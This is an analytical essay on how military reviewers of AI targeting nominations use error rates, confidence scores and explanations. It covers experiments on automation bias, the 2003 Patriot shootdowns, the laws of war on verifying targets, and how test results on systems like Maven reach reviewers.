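Yahli Shereshevsky, Michael Gross and Ryan Shandler tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel on a replica of a real AI targeting interface. In their project description, the University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. "Traditional" Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, they asked whether soldiers would defer to AI because it seems objective. The published paper, *Black Box Warfare* (2026), reports the opposite. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the intelligence came from human officers than from software, especially if the strike would cause heavy civilian harm (Shereshevsky, *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, 2026). The gap disappeared when the researchers supplied more detail.

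The abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), calls the added detail "explainable AI" features and attributes more thoughtful evaluation to them. According to a reader's summary on the same page, each strike in the second experiment came with three pieces of source data. The reader also noted that participants who felt more vengeful towards the adversary approved more strikes.

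This is the strongest evidence against the assumption that soldiers automatically defer to AI, and Shereshevsky is right that writers often repeat that assumption without testing it. But the experiment compared approval rates for strikes proposed by human analysts and by software. Suppose, with invented numbers, that soldiers approve 80% of the analysts' proposals and 70% of the software's, and that only half of the software's targets are genuine. The soldiers would count as averse to algorithms while still approving many bad targets. Detail that closed the gap by raising approval of the software's targets would then do harm. Whether the extra information improved the decisions depends on how often the software was right. Shereshevsky also warns that this is a single study with clear limitations.

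In a 2024 Australian study, *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues showed 81 officer cadets short films in which a stranger approached friendly troops. The cadets decided whether to shoot, and each scenario had a right answer. Some films had labels naming what object-recognition software had supposedly seen, and some of these labels were wrong. The labels made no statistically significant difference to how often cadets chose correctly.

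Dobos and colleagues suggest that the cadets trusted their own eyes, and that a warning beforehand that labels could be wrong may have led some to ignore them altogether. This helped when the labels were wrong, but may have hurt their decisions when the labels were right, because the cadets often misjudged what they saw. If the published estimates come from an ordinary logistic model, they imply that in one set of higher-resolution films, cadets made the right choice about 93% of the time when the stranger carried a rifle and only about 29% of the time when he or she carried a camera. Correct "camera" labels could have helped the cadets choose correctly more often, but apparently didn't.

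With 81 participants, though, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. In one set of films, the results are compatible with correct labels doing anything from cutting the odds of a right decision by about a quarter to more than tripling them, relative to the average across label types. Every group also received the warning, so the study can't show whether the warning caused the cadets to ignore the labels.

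### Stated accuracy

A review quoted by Kahn and colleagues found that people made more automation-bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. Better software may therefore make human review harder, because reviewers who rarely see mistakes stop looking for them. But it can still reduce the number of mistakes that get through. For example, if 20 in 100 nominations are wrong and reviewers catch 60% of those, eight get through. If improved software makes only five mistakes per 100 nominations and complacent reviewers catch just 20% of them, four get through.

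An accuracy figure could have a similar effect before the reviewer has seen any cases. In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (2019), Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach asked people to predict the outcomes of speed dates with a model's help. The model's stated accuracy affected how much people trusted it, but the size of the effect depended on how well they then saw it perform. Seeing a model's results can therefore correct the impression left by a misleading figure. Reviewers of scores for suspected militants seldom see such results, so a figure like Lavender's 90 percent could keep influencing their decisions long after it stopped being true.

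### Confidence scores

A confidence score is more useful in principle because it can differ from one nomination to the next. The best demonstration is an aviation study, *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids by Presenting Dynamic System Confidence Information* (2006), in which McGuirl and Sarter had 30 instructor pilots fly simulated approaches with an aid that detected ice on the aircraft. Half of the pilots knew only the aid's overall reliability. The other half also saw its current confidence level, and they stalled less often and were more likely to reverse their first response when that response wasn't working.

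Those pilots could feel within moments whether the aircraft was recovering, but reviewers judging from a still picture get no such signal. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy studied a situation closer to the reviewers' in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2020), where people guessed strangers' incomes from census data. Seeing the model's confidence scores helped participants judge when to trust it, but didn't make the decisions they reached with its help more accurate. The researchers' explanation is that a person also has to know something the model doesn't, because a low score shows that the model may be wrong but not what the right answer is.

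In targeting, a reviewer has a third option: sending a doubtful nomination back for more evidence. A confidence score could help the reviewer decide when to do that, even when the reviewer has no better answer than the software. The score would still need to be well calibrated, unlike those of the overconfident tool that the US Air Force tested in 2021.

### Explanations of single outputs

Explanations are supposed to help reviewers spot bad reasoning. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour and colleagues tested this by asking 457 American clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure from written case descriptions. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. A good model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 with explanations that highlighted parts of the chest X-ray. A model that the researchers had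 systematically biased lowered it by 11.3 points. Adding explanations that should have revealed the bias only reduced the drop to 9.1 points, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

There are several likely reasons. People may take the presence of an explanation as evidence that the system is competent, or feel that a system that provides one shares responsibility for the result. Explanations also take effort to read, so a busy reviewer may check that one exists without checking whether it makes sense.

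A more basic problem with software that scores people is that an accurate explanation of a score can make a mistaken nomination look better supported. A reviewer might see the three features that contributed most to a man's score: he changed phones twice, he calls a known militant every day, and he moved house last month. The list accurately describes how the model reached the score, but the militant could be his brother and the phone could previously have belonged to someone else. The reviewer would need to see who owned the phone and when, which is information about the input data.

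Explanations work better when they make an AI's answers easier to check. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Vasconcelos and colleagues had participants solve mazes with a simulated AI. People relied less on wrong answers when the maze was hard and the explanation gave them a quick way to check the route. The explanation didn't help when using it to check the route took as much work as solving the maze. For a vehicle detector, the equivalent might be a close-up of the supposed launch tube next to a picture of a real one. A summary of intelligence reports could link each sentence to the passage it came from.

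### Training on known failures

An army can show reviewers in advance how the software fails, instead of putting more on the screen. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey tested this approach on 24 engineering students in *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (2008). The students ran a simulated industrial process with an aid that diagnosed faults. Those who had seen wrong diagnoses during training later checked the aid's advice more thoroughly than those who had only been told that it could fail. The training reduced complacency but did not eliminate it.

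Experiencing a system's failures seems to work better than a general warning, which fits Wood's proposal that handlers join a system's training. For the same reason, targeting staff could spend a morning reviewing nominations the software got wrong, such as the crane trucks it misidentified as launchers.

There is less evidence so far that broader courses help. In *AI Literacy Assessment Revisited*, Bogart, Warrier and colleagues (2025) evaluated lessons for AI users in a US Navy robotics programme, with 13 trainees in each of two groups. Trainees did better on quizzes about the lessons but not on general tests of AI literacy. Scores on a test built around naval scenarios, such as a model trained on vague maintenance reports, tracked performance on some practical tasks more closely. These results are tentative because there were so few trainees, and the researchers did not measure whether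 trainees caught more of an AI system's errors.

Understanding a system better may not be enough to improve decisions. *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations* (Maathuis and Cools, 2025) cites a simulated search-and-rescue experiment in which people came to understand their robot partner better, but the team did not necessarily perform better.

### What Patriot crews knew in 2003

The Patriot air-defence system was known to misclassify aircraft, and in 2003 this contributed to the deaths of three airmen. Patriot crews shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18. The system had classified the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. American Patriot units fired on 11 targets during that phase of the Iraq war: nine Iraqi missiles and two friendly aircraft.

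*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), an Army Research Laboratory report, found that a series of operational tests had already revealed the classification problem. The developers didn't fully fix it, and information about it never reached operator training, tactics or standing procedures. Hawley adds that if users did hear of the problem, they did little about it. It is therefore unclear whether the crews' commanders didn't know about the problem or were complacent about it.

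Patriot crews had learned to trust the machine in a culture of "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question", a phrase Hawley quotes. The Army's board of inquiry criticised training that emphasised "rote drills versus the exercise of high-level judgment". Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reported that in a briefing the Army blamed 12 years of concentrating on ballistic missiles, during which officers lost some of the skills they needed to keep track of everything in the air. The control-station screen didn't make up for the lost skills, because it displayed the computers' conclusions as icons, which MIT Technology Review described.

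The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, pointed out that Patriot's operators had learned to trust largely automatic software designed for heavy missile attacks, but they faced nine missiles among some 41,000 flights by friendly aircraft. Patriot shot down only about one friendly aircraft per 20,000 of these flights, but nearly one in five of its targets was friendly. A crew that knew both figures would have had good reason to doubt any lone "missile" on the screen.

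Knowing them might not have been enough, because a crew that believes a missile is heading for its own radar has seconds to decide, and hesitating over a real one could be fatal. Too little trust in a system can also cause deaths. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected that output under extreme stress.

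The remedies went well beyond telling crews about the flaw. The Defense Science Board wanted to give operators more control over firing, change the software and displays, repair the system that identifies friendly aircraft, and set up safe corridors for returning planes. Hawley reports that it also recommended training on confusing scenarios with "unbriefed surprises". His own team urged the Army to rethink the operators' role and develop more expert crews. In a December 2004 statement, the U.S. Army said it had already changed hardware, software and tactics. Because it changed so much at once, nobody can tell how much difference any improvement in what crews knew made.

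The Patriot case is good evidence that an institution can know about a failure without telling the people who most need to know, but it is much weaker evidence of what disclosure alone achieves.

### From the laboratory to a targeting cell

None of the experiments comes close to reproducing the work of a targeting cell. Even the West Point study, one of the most relevant, differs from that work in most of the ways that matter.

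| | West Point experiment | Targeting cell |
|---|---|---|
| How often the advice is wrong | About half the time | Often unknown, and probably much less for clear pictures of vehicles |
| Decisions per person | Ten | Dozens a day for one Lavender officer, and possibly hundreds with Maven |
| The person's own evidence | Enough to find the answer in the easier rounds | Often the same data the software used |
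| What is at stake | A tiny fraction of a course grade | Lives, and the reviewer's career |
| Other people | None | Colleagues, agencies and a commander who wants targets |

Some of these differences probably lead the experiment to understate automation bias. People stay alert through ten decisions, but the Army targeter who found himself clicking "accept" had made far more. People also soon grow suspicious of an adviser that is wrong half the time. The higher stakes of real targeting could have the opposite effect, because higher stakes seem to have made the Israeli soldiers warier of software as expected civilian harm rose. The West Point study reproduced only the time limit fairly well, and only for analysts who glance at detections, not for a commander weighing a target folder.

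Feedback differs too. *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (2026) uses a game to study how people assign blame when results arrive late. Players have 30 seconds per decision and take advice from two AIs, one for attack and one for defence. The setup is closer to a targeting cell, where several programs may contribute to a strike and the damage assessment comes days later.

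Rank and orders are harder to reproduce in an experiment. Kahn and colleagues note that if procedures instruct staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with the organisation, and no individual need be biased. Much of what the Lavender officers described fits this. They knew the system made mistakes, and their superiors had decided those mistakes were acceptable. The commanders who reportedly bypassed warnings about old data before the Minab strike had also received the relevant information. An experiment on how individuals weigh advice can't predict what people will do when their commander has already decided to prioritise speed.

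Researchers also measure different things. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how studies measure reliance on AI, lists accuracy, how often people agree with the AI, how often they switch to its answer and how much they say they trust it. Only accuracy shows directly whether decisions improved. A display that raises trust and agreement may look like a success even if people are accepting more of the AI's errors.

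### A trial that could settle it

The most convincing test would be a randomised trial during a military exercise, with serving analysts and commanders, the real software and targets whose identity the organisers know. It would start from the false detections suggested earlier for testing Maven's users. The organisers should make them about as rare as the software's real mistakes, because people behave differently when half of what they see is wrong.

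Each analyst would get a random combination of three aids: the error rate for similar pictures, a calibrated confidence score, and training on past failures. Everyone would work some sessions at a comfortable pace and others at the pace of the first day in Iran. The main results would be the share of false targets approved and the share of real ones rejected. Organisers need both because a reviewer who rejected everything would approve no false targets.

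Such a trial is large but feasible. Suppose analysts normally approve 40% of false targets and the army wants an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 30%. By the standard formula, the trial would need about 360 false targets in each of the two groups compared, and doubling that number would allow for differences between analysts. If one nomination in 20 is false, 60 analysts per group would each have to review 240 nominations, which would take less than five hours at 72 seconds apiece. The same 120 analysts could test all three aids, because each aid goes to a random half of the participants. Testing whether an aid still works under time pressure could require a considerably larger trial.

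The trial should follow each target up to the commander, because the brief may omit an analyst's doubts. Some commanders could work under a rule that blocks any target with an unresolved warning, while others could override the warning. If false approvals fell only under the rule, the army would learn that limiting its commanders' discretion mattered more than giving them better information.

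## What the law requires a reviewer to know

The laws of war require people who plan or approve an attack to find out certain things first, and failing to do so can make a strike unlawful. States wrote the main rules into Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions in 1977. The Protocol doesn't mention software, so lawyers can argue over whether a reviewer who relies on an algorithm's target nomination has to know how often the algorithm is wrong.

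### The duties and whom they bind

| Duty | In the Protocol | What a reviewer needs in order to comply |
|---|---|---|
| Verify the target | Article 57: do "everything feasible" to verify that it is not civilian | Evidence of what the person or object is |
| Presume civilian status in case of doubt | Articles 50 and 52 | A sense of how much doubt remains |
| Weigh expected civilian harm | Articles 51 and 57: no attack if the harm would be "excessive" compared with the military advantage | An estimate of who is nearby and what the strike would achieve |
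| Cancel or suspend the attack | Article 57: if it "becomes apparent" that the target is not military | News that arrives after approval |

More than 170 states have joined the Protocol, but the United States, Israel and Iran have not. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis of the Minab strike, treats the definition of a military target and the precautions in Article 57 as customary law, which also binds states outside the Protocol. The presumption of civilian status is more contested. The Pentagon long denied that it was customary, but since 2023 its law of war manual has included an instruction for commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise.

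None of these texts sets a numerical threshold for doubt. When Britain ratified the Protocol, it declared that the presumption applies only if substantial doubt remains after a commander has assessed the information. A reviewer who doesn't know the system's precision can't tell whether the chance of a mistake is one in ten, which might not count as substantial doubt, or one in two, which surely would.

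Precision also affects the weighing of civilian harm. Staff normally identify a target first and estimate the harm to bystanders afterwards. Cox, a former US military lawyer, stressed that these are separate steps in a comment on Opinio Juris' article about Lavender. The estimate then takes for granted that the target is genuine, but if the identification is wrong, the person the army meant to kill is a civilian too. Suppose a strike would kill its target and $c$ bystanders, and the target is genuine with probability $p$. The expected number of civilians killed for each genuine target is

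$$\frac{c + (1-p)}{p}$$

With two bystanders at each strike, this comes to about 2.3 civilians per genuine target at 90% precision and about 7.3 at 36%. An officer who assumes that every target is genuine would expect two in both cases. The Protocol sets no acceptable ratio, and it is unsettled whether "expected" harm includes the chance of a mistaken identification. Still, a commander who knew both figures would find it hard to treat the two strikes as equally justified.

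### Whether "everything feasible" includes the error rate

On a narrow reading, the reviewer only has to check the target, because Article 57 requires planners to verify it but lets them choose how. A reviewer who has clear new footage of a launcher has verified it, and knowing the detector's error rate would add almost nothing. The duty also falls on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", who can divide the work, so testers could know the error rate while the reviewer checks only the target.

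The word "feasible" also limits the duty. Britain declared that the word means practicable or practically possible given all the circumstances at the time, including military ones. For example, a ship's crew can't stop to read a test report while a missile is approaching.

On the broader reading, verifying a target includes asking how reliable the evidence is. A reviewer who has only a score must decide how much it proves, and that depends on how often such scores are wrong. Just Security argues that Article 57 requires, at minimum, reasonably current target data. A record's age is a fact about the evidence, not the target. If the law requires reviewers to ask how old their evidence is, it is hard to see why it wouldn't also require them to ask how reliable it is.

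Intelligence services commonly grade human sources for reliability, often on a scale from A to F, and pass the grade along with the report, although defenders of the narrow reading might reply that no treaty requires commanders to calculate an informant's past accuracy. The equivalent for software would be an error rate shown beside the nomination.

How much effort the law can demand depends on whether anyone has measured the error rate. If testers have, reading the figure takes seconds, and it would be hard to say that a review that left it out did "everything feasible". If nobody has, an analyst can't measure it in the middle of a shift, but the command could have done so months earlier. Article 57 also requires "constant care" to spare civilians, a duty that, according to Just Security, applies throughout planning as well as at approval.

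No international court appears to have decided which reading is correct. The broader reading is more convincing when a nomination depends mostly on software, such as a score based on phone records, while the narrower one is enough when the reviewer can plainly see a tank. Neither would require an analyst to study the training data, but the broader reading gives a command good reason to find out whether that data included civil defence workers as militants.

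### The reasonable commander

Courts judge a commander by the information available at the time. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia applied this standard in 2003 to Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general whose forces besieged Sarajevo. It asked what a "reasonably well-informed person" in the commander's circumstances, making reasonable use of the available information, could have expected. Britain's declaration likewise refers to information "reasonably available" to the commander. If a reviewer could have requested a file that contained an error rate, that rate may be reasonably available even if nobody put it on the screen.

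The standard allows for some mistakes. In 2000, a committee reviewed NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia for the prosecutor of the UN war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. It said that the duty to do everything feasible is high but not absolute, and that commanders must set up an effective system for gathering and evaluating information about targets. It added that if precautions work in a very high percentage of cases, a few failures don't necessarily make them inadequate.

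An army that treats targeting errors statistically, as an officer said the Israeli military did, could cite this in its defence, but only if it had measured how often its precautions work. Even then, one success rate for a whole campaign could hide a group of targets for which those precautions usually fail.

The committee also found it inappropriate to hold NATO's senior leaders criminally responsible for bombing the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, because officials at another agency had given them wrong information. Commanders may therefore rely to some extent on what an institution tells them. Whether they may rely on software in the same way probably depends on whether anyone in the institution has tested it and would tell them about its failures.

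The law does not require a lawyer to check every target either. The Protocol only requires that legal advisers be available to commanders "when necessary". Christopher Elliott, writing in Opinio Juris, estimated that perhaps ten Israeli lawyers were on duty at a time in the first week of the Gaza war, when the air force was striking about 36 targets an hour. Each lawyer would have had to review a target every 17 minutes, and he doubted they could do so diligently. Cox replied that legal review of every file is best practice, but isn't always possible or required. He had worked on thousands of such reviews and recalled several in which his concerns prevented strikes that would have killed or injured civilians. Both may be right, since it can be lawful to skip a review even if that review would have prevented civilian deaths.

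### Reviewers with and without the error rate

Suppose software gives a man a high score, and an officer approves a strike on him at home because of it. Of the people the system flags, 90% are correctly identified, but this man turns out to be a civilian.

If nobody told the officer the error rate, the only question on the narrow reading is whether the officer checked the man properly. A 20-second check that he was male would not be enough, and knowing the error rate would not have improved it. On the broader reading, it matters why the officer didn't know. An officer who could have asked for the figure and didn't may be at fault. If the command withheld it, whoever made that decision is mainly at fault. If nobody ever tested the system, the state may have breached its duty even though no individual reviewer did.

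An officer who knew that one name in ten was wrong and went ahead has not broken the law merely by accepting some risk, because every method of targeting makes mistakes. But that error rate is a reason to investigate further, and failing to do so when there was time is difficult to defend on either reading.

Much then depends on urgency, and an army can often wait a day before bombing a junior militant's home. The military could answer that the man might disappear and that it had tens of thousands of names to check. The second point is about staffing, which does affect what is feasible, but it is less persuasive when the army itself chose to put so many names on the list.

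Criminal law can favour the officer who knew less. Under the Rome Statute, which governs the International Criminal Court, a war crime generally requires intent and knowledge. According to Just Security, even gross negligence is not enough, and "should have known" does not translate well into liability. An officer or army worried about prosecution might therefore prefer not to learn a system's error rate. The duty of precaution helps counter this incentive because it does not excuse people who could easily have found out.

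Elliott calls killing someone solely on the output of a crude model "reckless and undeniably criminal", but "undeniably" goes too far because courts apply different standards. The Yugoslavia tribunal accepted recklessness for unlawful attacks on civilians, whereas the Rome Statute usually requires more than that. Knowing a model's average error rate is also well short of knowing that a particular man is a civilian.

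### Legal analysis of the Minab strike

The duty to verify a target is easier to apply to the Minab strike than to a strike on a suspected militant, because a current image could have shown that the building was a school. Just Security concludes that failing to verify the site was a separate violation from hitting a civilian building. It is hard to argue that a check was not feasible, since the target was fixed, the United States could observe the area, and unclassified satellite images showed that the site had changed.

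The analysis also finds that the attack breached the rule against attacking civilian objects, because the building was a school. The United States allows for a mistake if the belief that the target was military was both sincere and reasonable. Under that standard, whether the attack broke the rule also depends on how carefully officers checked.

If accurate, CNN's later report that commanders bypassed alerts about old intelligence strengthens both criticisms. Commanders could have delayed the strike on a fixed site like this one, even if the alerts covered too many targets for analysts to clear in time.

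According to Just Security, three missiles hit the compound, and the second struck a prayer room to which the principal had reportedly moved pupils after the first. If officers saw what the first missile had hit and could still have stopped the others, the duty to cancel required them to do so. If they launched all three with no plan to check between strikes, they had no opportunity to discover a mistake in time. The investigators would need the launch times and a record of what the officers could see.

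Just Security considers a war crimes prosecution unlikely, because nobody in the targeting chain appears to have known that the building was a school. A commander can also be criminally responsible for consciously disregarding information that clearly indicated a crime by subordinates. The reported alerts probably don't meet that test, because they warned only that the intelligence was old, not that it was wrong about this building.

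A charge of dereliction of duty under American military law looks more realistic. A prosecutor would have to show that someone had a duty, knew or should have known of it, and failed, at least through negligence, to perform it. The charge applies only to uniformed personnel, not to civilian analysts or contractors. Prosecutors would also have to tie the failure to one person, which is hard when several reviewers have left the same entry unchanged over the years.

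Noticing the playground did not require knowing Maven's error rate, so the case mainly supports a duty to check the age and source of a record. That duty includes checking the source of any recommendation from Maven. Just Security warns that Maven may have given the old label "a false aura of analytical confidence".

### Legal reviews of new weapons

Article 36 of the Protocol also requires a legal check long before a reviewer sees a target. A state that develops or acquires a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States is not bound by the article but reviews its weapons as a matter of policy.

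It is unclear whether Article 36 covers decision-support software. The software destroys nothing itself, and if the article covered everything that informs an attack, lawyers would have to review maps and binoculars. But the phrase "means or method of warfare" must cover more than weapons, or it would be unnecessary. A program that scores a whole population and sends the top names to strike planners changes how an army fights in a way that binoculars do not. Perhaps the most sensible test is how far the army relies on the output. By that test, Lavender would have needed a review no later than when the army approved its sweeping use.

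A legal review could help operators by setting conditions, such as banning a detector's use in terrain where nobody has tested it. Lawyers could set that condition only if they had seen test results broken down by terrain. They would also have to decide when a retrained model counts as new and needs its own review. When engineers retrained Maven's algorithms overnight for Ukraine, a full legal review of the new version would have taken far longer than the training.

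### Directive 3000.09

American policy is more specific than the treaty about what people must understand. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires training and doctrine that ensure operators and commanders "understand the functioning, capabilities, and limitations of a system's autonomy". That understanding must cover realistic operational conditions, including what an adversary might do to the system.

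This names commanders, so it goes further than the ethical principle quoted earlier, which mentions only "relevant personnel". The directive does not mention error rates, but a person could hardly understand a detector's limitations in haze without some idea of how often it fails there. The directive also requires legal reviews when the military acquires or modifies autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons.

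These rules probably don't apply to Maven or similar software, though they would resolve much of the critics' complaint if they did. The directive excludes "systems that are not weapon systems". Its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes functions such as "cuing potential targets to operators", so a detector built into a missile launcher would be covered. The Pentagon's dictionary defines a weapon system as one or more weapons together with the equipment, services and people needed to make them self-sufficient. Someone could argue that this equipment includes targeting software, but a Tomahawk will fly to coordinates from any source, so Maven is useful to it but not necessary.

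The directive could therefore cover a detector built into a launcher but not the same detector running at headquarters, where its nominations may lead to many more strikes.

The current public text appears to be the January 2023 version. The presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 allowed 90 days for an update, and that period ended in early September. Gallego (2026), a US senator, wrote to the Pentagon a week after the memorandum to ask how it would limit the risks of any revision that shortened testing or reduced the human judgement of commanders and operators.

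The update could also settle what the directive covers. According to Just Security, it is unclear where the policy places AI agents that propose courses of action to commanders. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that people still read the directive as being about drones and munitions, and that it should cover any software capable of selecting and engaging targets without further human intervention. That definition would include a program that could carry out a strike alone, even if a person currently approves each one, but exclude software that can only make recommendations. CSIS also describes its proposal as covering any agent whose actions can lead to a kill, which is much broader and would include Lavender. The update's drafters would have to choose between these two definitions.

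Until then, targeting software falls mostly under softer guidance. A 2021 memo set out six tenets for responsible AI, and the Government Accountability Office (GAO) asked officials on ten Pentagon projects about them. Some of these projects identify targets automatically or support tactical decisions. Four of the ten officials said their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets, according to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Some projects were at an early stage, and most teams had taken at least initial steps. But Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, said the tenets are a memo and "not a department instruction".

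### British and NATO wording

Britain's 2022 defence AI policy covers more software than the American directive, because it applies to AI throughout defence, including systems that only advise, but its requirements are less detailed. It requires that "relevant individuals" appropriately understand the systems and their outputs, and that designers build in ways to provide this understanding. It allows for some machine-learning systems being hard to explain fully, and in those cases calls for enough auditing of the system or its outputs to satisfy the people accountable for it.

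Including outputs is useful because a reviewer could understand a model in general and still misread the score for one proposed target. NATO's 2021 principles are vaguer, calling for AI that is "appropriately understandable and transparent". Neither text says whether a commander who approves targets counts as a relevant person, and neither mentions error rates. An army could therefore claim to comply after giving its reviewers a short briefing.

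### The Geneva talks

States have also been discussing autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. On 21 November 2026 they gave a group of government experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an international instrument, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). States will decide only afterwards whether the instrument becomes a binding protocol or a voluntary framework.

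The convention's 128 members decide by consensus, so a few can block a treaty that most want. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that support or are open to negotiating binding rules. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law covers the technology. The conference's Swiss president called the result a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules.

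The experts have worked on draft wording for years, but states have not yet agreed on what users of these weapons must understand. In a report adopted in 2023, the group asked for appropriate training and instructions for operators. Jurist mentions no requirement more detailed than that in its account of the November decision. The text could still include a duty to know a system's tested limits, but a state that wants to keep its test results secret would have reason to object.

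The instrument will probably not cover decision-support software. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that international forums have no agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapons. UN guidance, like the American definition, covers only systems that engage targets without human intervention. That leaves out a program that proposes targets for a person to approve, even if the approval takes 20 seconds. Drafters could include such programs by counting approval as human intervention only if the person had the time and information to reject the target. This condition would be hard to verify, and governments that use targeting software would probably resist it.

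Promises of human control tend to leave the same gap. The ICRC wants "meaningful human control", and American policy calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase that Just Security says has no agreed definition. In a 2016 statement, the US mission to the UN defended keeping the phrase flexible, arguing that the right level depends on the situation. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) reports that Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill in June 2026 to keep people in authority over lethal force.

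Some flexibility is reasonable, but a flexible rule could still require a command to tell its reviewers the system's measured error rate in conditions like those of the attack, or that nobody has measured it.

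## Who tests the systems and who sees the results

A command can give its reviewers an error rate only if someone has measured one and passed it on. People who think reviewers need to check only the target usually assume that someone does this. The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 show that it doesn't always happen, because testers had found the classification problem but the operators' training never covered it. Outsiders can establish fairly well which offices are responsible for testing Maven, but they can see hardly any of the results.

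### From the developer to the reviewer

If a tester finds that the detector from the invented farm case mistakes crane trucks for launchers in hazy, low-angle pictures, several organisations have to pass that finding on before the analyst at the screen can use it. For American military software, the finding roughly follows the route described below, though practice varies between programs.

| Who has the finding | What they would write down | Who could normally read it |
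|---|---|---|
| Developer | Test logs, records of the training data, release notes | The company, and the military as far as the contract allows |
| Military testers | A report on the conditions they tested and the failures they saw | The program office and cleared officials with a need to know |
| Program office | A decision to release the version, with any limits on its use | The commands that receive it, and auditors |
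| Command | Local settings, instructions, training material | Its own staff, depending on their role |
| Reviewer | "Accept" or "reject" for each detection | Whoever keeps the system's logs |

The testers write for an official who must decide whether to release the software, so they may put their findings about the crane trucks in an annex. The program office may then shorten the report to "performance acceptable". A target folder loses its caveats in much the same way before it reaches the commander.

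According to CSIS, from 2022 the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) produced Maven's computer-vision models, while the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office paid for the licences and managed the text functions. Test results on vehicle detection would therefore have started at the NGA, and results on text summaries at the Chief Digital and AI Office. An officer reading a language model's summary of vehicle detections would have needed both sets of results.

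The NGA was also the authorizing official, the person or office that formally accepts the risk of running software on a military network. Authorization is mainly about cybersecurity, so a system can be fully authorized even if nobody has measured how it performs in haze.

In 1983 Congress created a separate office, the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), to judge whether weapons work in realistic conditions. It reports to the defence secretary and to Congress, and so has less reason than a program office to present a system favourably. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) has no chapter on Maven among those on department-wide programs, although it has one on an older command-and-control system. The report therefore provides no independent public verdict on Maven, but others may have tested the system thoroughly, and DOT&E may have reported on it in secret.

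### Why results don't reach reviewers

Classification only partly explains why reviewers of targets may not see test results, since they already have security clearances and work with secret imagery and intercepts every day. A clearance doesn't entitle them to read everything at that level. They also need an official reason to read a document, and a test report may be in a more restricted category than the imagery because it describes how to hide from the detector.

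Trade secrets are another barrier. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (Browne and Bailey, 2025) advises the military to secure data rights in its contracts so that it isn't stuck with an opaque model it can't inspect or update. Browne works for the US Air Force and Bailey for the National Intelligence University. A contractor has a fair interest in protecting its model's weights, its training methods and images it paid to collect. It has a much weaker claim to keep secret how many crane trucks its detector got wrong in the government's own tests. A rival couldn't copy the model from that number, though it might use the number in its sales pitches.

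Browne and Bailey point out that a model that was ready when the military fielded it can become "un-ready" after retraining or as its performance drifts. They want version control and continued monitoring. A reviewer can tell whether a test report still applies only if the report and the screen both show the model's version. When engineers retrained Maven's algorithms overnight for Ukraine, all earlier test results were for a model that staff there no longer used.

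The same version can also perform differently in different commands because it receives different data. A command in the Arctic or the Pacific has different sensors, terrain and no-strike records from Central Command. An officer who transfers between commands may keep habits that suited the previous command's data. It also isn't clear that every command has the same software. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon appoints new Maven Smart System program director* (2026) reports that an official did not directly answer when asked whether all commands could use the latest technology through Maven.

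### Documents meant to travel with a model

Software researchers have already designed documents that could give reviewers this kind of information. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019), Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed a short document to accompany each model, giving its intended uses, its test results under different conditions and its known limits. In *Datasheets for Datasets*, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed a similar record for training data, stating who collected it and how, who labelled it and what it leaves out. A datasheet for Lavender's training data would have recorded that the data included civil defence workers.

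In November 2023, the Pentagon published a Responsible AI Toolkit that takes project teams through questions about risk, testing and documentation. The toolkit was voluntary, so teams could ignore it. Even the tenets behind it had limited influence on the projects that federal auditors examined. It is unclear how many teams still use the toolkit in 2026.

Britain went further in November 2024 with JSP 936, a directive on dependable AI that covers a system's whole life and makes named senior officers responsible for it. Those officers must answer for the evidence, but the directive doesn't by itself give analysts any of it.

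Browne and Bailey address the reviewer's problem more directly. They propose that a military AI system should pass five gates before anyone fields it: alignment with commanders' intent, justified confidence from testing, governance, data readiness and human readiness. The last gate requires users to understand what the system can and can't do, so an excellent detector would fail if nobody had told its users about the crane trucks. They concede that the process could be slow, because an AI system may need thousands of test cases where a mechanical one needs few.

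### The March memo and the January strategy

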